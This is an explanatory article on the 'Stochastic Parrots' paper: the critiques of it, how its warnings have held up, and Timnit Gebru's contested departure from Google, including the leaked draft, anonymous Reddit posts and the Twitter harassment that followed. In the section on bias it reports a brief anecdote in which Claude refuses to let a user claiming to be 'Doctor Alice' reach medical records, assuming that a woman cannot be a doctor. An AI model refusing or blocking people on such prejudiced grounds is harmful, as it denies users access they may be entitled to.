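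After an exchange with Gebru and others, Goldberg added that the passage could also be read as advice about risks for developers to weigh, in which case much of his complaint would no longer apply. The wording favors this milder reading. The section on harms often describes them conditionally, such as what follows if someone publishes a model's text, and "Stochastic Parrots" recommends careful selection and documentation of data, not a ban on offensive words. Some readers also objected that web text is a poor sample of how people use language. Goldberg replied that he had meant only that a model should reflect its own data. He conceded that current models probably failed even at that, since they tended to exaggerate what was common and neglect what was rare.

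Another commenter on his critique, Roman Werpachowski, argued that the smaller datasets the paper proposes may leave out small groups altogether. A German credit dataset that fairness researchers often use has 1,000 entries, so it is unlikely to include many of the country's roughly 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority. Selecting data by hand can also replace the web's bias with that of the person choosing.

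Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science, was much harsher in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which he based on a draft of "Stochastic Parrots" that was circulating in December 2020. He granted that the paper raised important questions and agreed that passing off GPT-3's paragraphs as coherent thought was dangerous. But he charged that it was advocacy in the form of research. He said it cited hardly any opposing views, listed harms without benefits, and rested on twelve unstated assumptions, including that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst off and that somebody exists who is wise enough to choose the training data.

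The point about benefits is a good one, because an emissions figure cannot show that a model is a bad idea unless one also knows what the model is for. The published paper discusses a benefit, automatic captions, but only briefly and near the end. Bender answered in a University of Washington article that the people who benefit are not the same as the people who are harmed, so adding everything up hides the problem. That is a serious argument about fairness, and it is also the kind of premise that Lissack wanted the paper to state.

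Other parts of his case are weak. He compared the paper's one-sidedness to the work of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented data, although readers can check a literature review against its listed sources, which they cannot do with invented data. He also demanded that the paper declare its assumptions, which researchers seldom do. As one commenter wrote in reply to Goldberg's similar complaint, papers that assume bigger models are better do not state this as a point of view.

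### Have the warnings come true?

In March 2023 Gebru's institute, DAIR, held *Stochastic Parrots Day*, an event about the paper. DAIR said that many of the harms the paper warned about had occurred, and gave two examples. The first, an engineer's claim that a chatbot was sentient, closely fits the paper's account of how readers interpret generated text. The second, the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content, is a real concern of the ethics camp but isn't in the paper's list of harms.

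A blog essay that thdr posted to the technology forum Hacker News in June 2026 went further. The thread is titled *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true*. As quoted there, the essay credits the paper with warning that models would be fluent without understanding, amplify bias, damage the environment, depend on data too large to audit, and concentrate power in a few companies.

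Commenters pointed out that the paper is organized differently and is more careful. For instance, it describes synthetic text ending up in later training data as a risk, not a certainty. The essay also calls the fifth warning the one that "Google cared about most", but Dean's email mentions only energy and bias. The paper argues that high costs limit who can take part in research, but cultural control by a few companies is largely the essay's addition.

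**Bias.** One Hacker News user described a demonstration from about a year earlier, with an app that was supposed to give medical records only to doctors. The app knew its user as a receptionist called Alice. When the user claimed to be Doctor Alice, Anthropic's Claude refused, saying that Alice was a woman and so could not be a doctor. Another Hacker News user guessed that Claude had been told about a male doctor but not a female one, and asked whether anyone had tried the test with the sexes reversed. Nobody reported trying this. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence of bias, though the failure is almost exactly the paper's example of people talking as if "doctor" implied a man.

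Amplification of bias is harder to judge, because developers now train models further after they have learned from web text. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others and can reduce a bias in the data or introduce a new one. Commenters in the thread cited Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a case of deliberate tuning. The paper traces bias mainly to who writes on the web. For current systems, it also matters who sets the rewards, which is close to Goldberg's question about who gets to decide.

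**Documentation.** The paper's complaint about undocumented training data still applies. GPT-3's training data were not public in 2021, and the leading companies generally don't publish theirs today. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but that falls well short of the paper's request for a record of what is in the data and why someone chose it. The essay's example of why this matters, according to a commenter, was an image model whose training data contained child sexual abuse material.

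**Understanding.** The paper's boldest claim, that language models don't understand language, has fared worst, at least as most readers took it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In 2021 the evidence against understanding was that models had used accidental clues to pass tests, but such clues couldn't have given away the answer to a problem nobody had solved. The paper also said that models stitch text together "haphazardly", which is the wrong word for however this one produced a correct argument that mathematicians had missed for 80 years.

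One Hacker News user concluded the opposite, that proving theorems must never have needed understanding, since a machine can do it by recombining symbols. Another called this circular, because if nothing a model does can count as understanding, no result is evidence either way. That objection is fair, and someone who denies that the OpenAI model understood the problem needs to say what understanding would have added.

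"Stochastic Parrots" says that a language model has no intention to communicate and no picture of its reader's mind, and writing a proof doesn't show that it has either. The paper also claims that a model's text rests on no "model of the world", but research on the inside of models counts against this. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a version of Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model was using a stored fact about geography as an intermediate step, which is hard to describe as joining words without reference to their meaning.

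Some of the disagreement comes from changes in language models since 2021. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict text, and argued that meaning could not come from form alone. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming also trains a model on whether its answers are correct, which is information that was not in the text. A model that can run code or search the web also receives results from outside itself. One can therefore accept the 2021 argument for systems trained only on text and still deny that it applies to current ones.

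This defense saves the argument but weakens the paper's advice. "Stochastic Parrots" asked whether high scores on language tests were leading researchers "down the garden path", and it advised the field to change direction. Developers made these systems by starting with large language models and continuing with the approach the paper had warned against. That approach has produced results, at least in mathematics.

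## How did Gebru leave Google, and what part did r/MachineLearning play?

"Stochastic Parrots" began in September 2020, when Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. Bender hadn't, so they decided to do it together, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team. In October Jeff Dean praised Gebru in her annual review and suggested that she help make language software consistent with Google's AI principles. When she told him about the draft, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite. Gebru's job at Google ended less than two months later.

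### The order to withdraw the paper

The team submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day, Vice reported. They then sent it to FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

On 19 November, a week before Thanksgiving, Gebru got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting. There, Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research and the boss of Gebru's manager, told her to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November. Kacholia said product leaders and others at the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why.

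Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections that he was to read to Gebru but not send her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. By Gebru's account, the unnamed reviewers thought the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak about the technology, but they proposed no specific changes. She spent the holiday writing a six-page response and asked how she might revise the paper. On Monday 30 November Kacholia replied, asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it.

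Gebru sent two emails on 1 December. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would remove her own name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team.

The second email went to Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at Google Brain, and Platformer published it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that women made up about 14% of the organization's recent hires, and that Bengio had hired 39% women but gained nothing by it. She described the order to retract the paper as "silencing marginalized voices" and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google's leaders.

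Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", because parts of her message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", according to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. Gebru, who was on vacation in Texas, found the email after one of her staff messaged to ask whether she had resigned.

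### Did she resign?

Dean told employees on 3 December that Google accepted "her decision to resign". She had set conditions in writing and said she would leave if Google didn't meet them, and Google had declined. Dean said the conditions included telling her the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and the exact feedback each had given.

Gebru's side points out that she had offered to leave after a handover, on a date still to be agreed, and that Google ended her employment the same day it answered. Bengio, her manager, knew of no resignation. Vice added that California law treats workers as fired if they give notice with a date and then lose the job immediately. The rule as Vice describes it fits Gebru's case only loosely, because she had proposed to negotiate a date but hadn't named one.

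The two sides disagree much more about what to call Gebru's departure than about what the emails contained. According to VentureBeat (2020), Gebru and Mitchell said that Gebru had never offered to resign, which is hard to reconcile with her conditional offer to leave. But Kacholia ended Gebru's employment immediately and gave Gebru's conduct as the reason, which an employer who is only accepting a resignation has no need to do. "Fired" is therefore the better word for what happened on 2 December, although Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving.

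### Was the paper late for review?

Dean also wrote that the team had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it went to the conference before reviewers had responded. Gebru's team answered in a letter published on 7 December through Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees that had organized protests in 2018. According to the team, most of Google's internal reviews took place just before a paper's deadline, and 41% after it. The team also wrote that nearly 30 colleagues had already read the paper and that Bengio was among those who had approved it.

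Dean may well have been right about the rule, even if the team was also right that reviews often didn't follow it. But if 41% of reviews came after the deadline, lateness can't explain why Google ordered this paper retracted. The team also wrote that the authors received no written feedback and no chance to revise, even though the final version wasn't due for more than a month. Dean wrote in his email that the authors were told why the paper fell short. Both accounts could be true if someone read the reasons aloud to the authors without giving them a written copy.

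Google had tightened its control over research that year. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) describes a new "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or categories of race and gender. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) reports that the new review was in addition to the standard check for problems such as trade secrets.

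Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote another paper on the risks of large language models, complained to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 that Google's lawyers had made "deeply insidious" edits to it, such as changing "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". In the email, quoted in BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he wrote that the lawyers had also made his team delete references to Google's technology. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected legal terms. Carlini's team published after receiving a list of changes, which Gebru had also requested for her paper.

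Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper or why. Google said that managers had held back details because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company. One employee who knew the review process said resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, and others suspected a turf battle with rival ethics teams. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper". FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper, which weakens Dean's claim that it wasn't good enough to publish, though a company may set a different standard from a conference.

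### The megathread and the leaked draft

r/MachineLearning had a "Timnit Gebru and Google Megathread", a single thread meant to hold the discussion of one subject. People outside Reddit picked up a draft of the paper from it, as well as anonymous stories about Gebru's time at Google.

A user called tan linked to the draft in a comment on Tildes, a smaller discussion site. The thread was titled *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. Whoever prepared the file had covered the authors' names and other details with pink boxes. Tan used a drawing program to delete the boxes and found the text underneath.

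Journalists at several outlets also had copies, but the public link on Reddit gave anyone the full text about three months before publication, when most people had only Dean's criticism and news summaries to go on. Simonite reports that many AI researchers who read the circulating draft found it neither controversial nor particularly remarkable, and that sympathy for Gebru grew. The leak also helped her critics, including Michael Lissack, who wrote his critique from the copy on Reddit.

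Early readers were judging an unfinished draft. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that her team had sought comments from people who build language models, use them or try to reduce their biases, and from people likely to disagree with the paper. She still wanted to address those comments before releasing it.

### The anonymous posts

The best-documented of the anonymous stories is about an argument at Google in the summer of 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. On an internal mailing list for new AI research, a man posted an enthusiastic message about a text generator that had just become available for commercial use. Gebru replied with a warning from a prominent woman in the field that such systems sometimes produce racist and sexist language. Other researchers replied to the man without mentioning her comment. Gebru objected that they were ignoring her and called this a common and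 toxic pattern. This led to a heated debate about racism and sexism at work.

A Google researcher recounted the incident to Simonite, who notes that anonymous Reddit posts also describe it. The researcher saw it as an example of how Gebru's manner could make colleagues avoid her, or avoid some technical subjects for fear of an argument about race and gender. Gebru agrees that the dispute became heated. She says one man wrote to her privately that he wasn't surprised people harassed her online. She also says the argument was productive because it forced people to pay attention to what she and other women had experienced at Google.

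Gebru confirms that the quarrel happened, but it is harder to judge from outside how typical it was and who behaved badly. The Reddit posts add little independent support for the researcher's view, since the researcher who spoke to Wired could also have written them.

Google employees had good reason to stay anonymous. The researcher who criticized Gebru had no permission to speak to the press, and neither did another Google researcher, who told Simonite that Gebru's departure had felt like a punch to the gut. Pseudonyms on Reddit let such people speak without risking their jobs. But while a reporter can find out who a source is and where they work, readers of the megathread had no comparable way to tell whether a post came from a real colleague, someone repeating gossip or an outsider with a grudge.

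People posed as Google employees on Twitter. One account, named Jeff Jeffries, claimed to belong to someone at Google Brain, and another, named Bili Franklin, to a Google product manager. A Google spokesperson said that neither person worked there, according to Schiffer's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google* (2021), a report for The Verge. Nobody appears to have checked the Reddit accounts in the same way.

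Even so, the podcast Blocked and Reported discussed "throwaway" posts from the megathread, made from accounts created for a single purpose. Its hosts then had trouble finding the posts again until a listener sent them a link.

### Domingos and Lissack on Twitter

Pedro Domingos, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington, was already arguing that December against ethics reviews of technical papers. NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, had begun asking authors to describe how their research might affect society. Anima Anandkumar, another machine learning researcher, called Domingos an extremist and urged the community to get rid of people like him. She also published a list of people to block, some of whom had only liked his posts. After a backlash she withdrew the list, apologized and closed her Twitter account.

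On 11 December, Domingos turned his attention to Gebru. He insisted that Google had not fired her, called her defenders "deranged activists" and said she had been creating a toxic environment at Google, although he had no apparent inside knowledge. According to Goforth's *Men in tech are harassing Black female computer scientist* (2021), he often joined threads over the following weeks to criticize her, sometimes linking to anonymous Reddit comments about her. Lissack also posted screenshots of critical Reddit comments.

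Both men were looking for criticism of Gebru, so the comments they chose can't show what the forum's users generally thought. Reposting a comment on Twitter also separated it from any replies that had disputed it. On 31 December Domingos retweeted screenshots from Blind, an anonymous forum that checks for a company email address, and presented them as what "people inside Google think". The Blind post may well have come from an employee, but it gave only one person's hostile opinion, and the account that shared it was Bili Franklin's.

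Lissack tweeted roughly 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about the controversy. He also reported Bender to her university for "research misconduct", told Alex Hanna of Gebru's team that she was "next", and wrote to the husband of a woman who had been collecting screenshots of his tweets. Gebru and others said he was stalking and harassing them. Twitter suspended his account on 1 February 2021 and restored it eight days later.

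Other messages were openly racist. Anonymous accounts told Gebru to "go back to Africa" or said Google had hired her only because she was Black. Neither Schiffer nor Goforth says who ran those accounts. Gebru said Domingos and others "hide behind civility and enable the trolls", though she did not accuse him of writing such things himself. She also blamed Dean, whom people had tagged in many of the posts, for months of silence. On 1 March he wrote that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who didn't want it and that such behavior had "no place in scientific discourse".

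Domingos denied running a fake account. He told Goforth that Gebru had started the conflict, that she and her allies had defamed and harassed him, and that he had a right to defend his name. At one point Gebru swore at him, and he cited her reply as an example of how an AI ethicist talks. He had published advice on fighting "cancel culture" that recommended goading opponents into overreaching and mocking them "mercilessly".

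Lissack told Goforth that his only goal had been to discredit the paper, and said "Mission accomplished". He was more contrite with Schiffer about Twitter's pull on people: "I'm guilty. It happened. I'll learn from it." But he defended his messages to the woman with the screenshots, saying she had organized a campaign to have him banned. He also compared his treatment to the Salem witch trials.

### What followed at Google

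*Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that the protest letter had more than 1,400 signatures by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google employees. By 15 December, more than 2,600 employees and 4,300 other people had signed. They called the treatment of the paper "unprecedented research censorship". Some outside researchers began refusing to do unpaid conference reviews of Google's papers.

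On 16 December the remaining members of the Ethical AI team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their chain of command. "We have lost trust in her as a leader", they wrote of Kacholia, according to Fortune (2020). Google never reinstated Gebru. In February 2021 it put Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice presidents, in charge of ten teams that worked on responsible AI, including the Ethical AI team. Kacholia no longer oversaw that team, Fortune (2021) reported.

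Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. She had used an automated script to search her work email for notes on discrimination, and Google's security system had flagged her in January. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing.

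The same day, Google's research executives told staff they would change the review process. A questionnaire would assess each project's risks, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and assigned a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify it. He also said he was sorry that the company hadn't handled Gebru's exit more sensitively. But a Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial subjects would now need more input from lawyers and product teams. Researchers could expect clearer rules, but Gebru had complained that unnamed people could stop a paper, and some of those people would now have a larger formal role.

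Bengio left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google. David Baker, a director who had been there for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment. FAccT, the conference that published "Stochastic Parrots", dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question Google's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

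Gebru concluded that the field needed more research not funded by technology companies or the military. In 2021 she founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR) with more than $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, according to *Timnit Gebru*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. In February 2022 Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker left the Ethical AI team to join DAIR and published their resignation letters in *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales* (2022).
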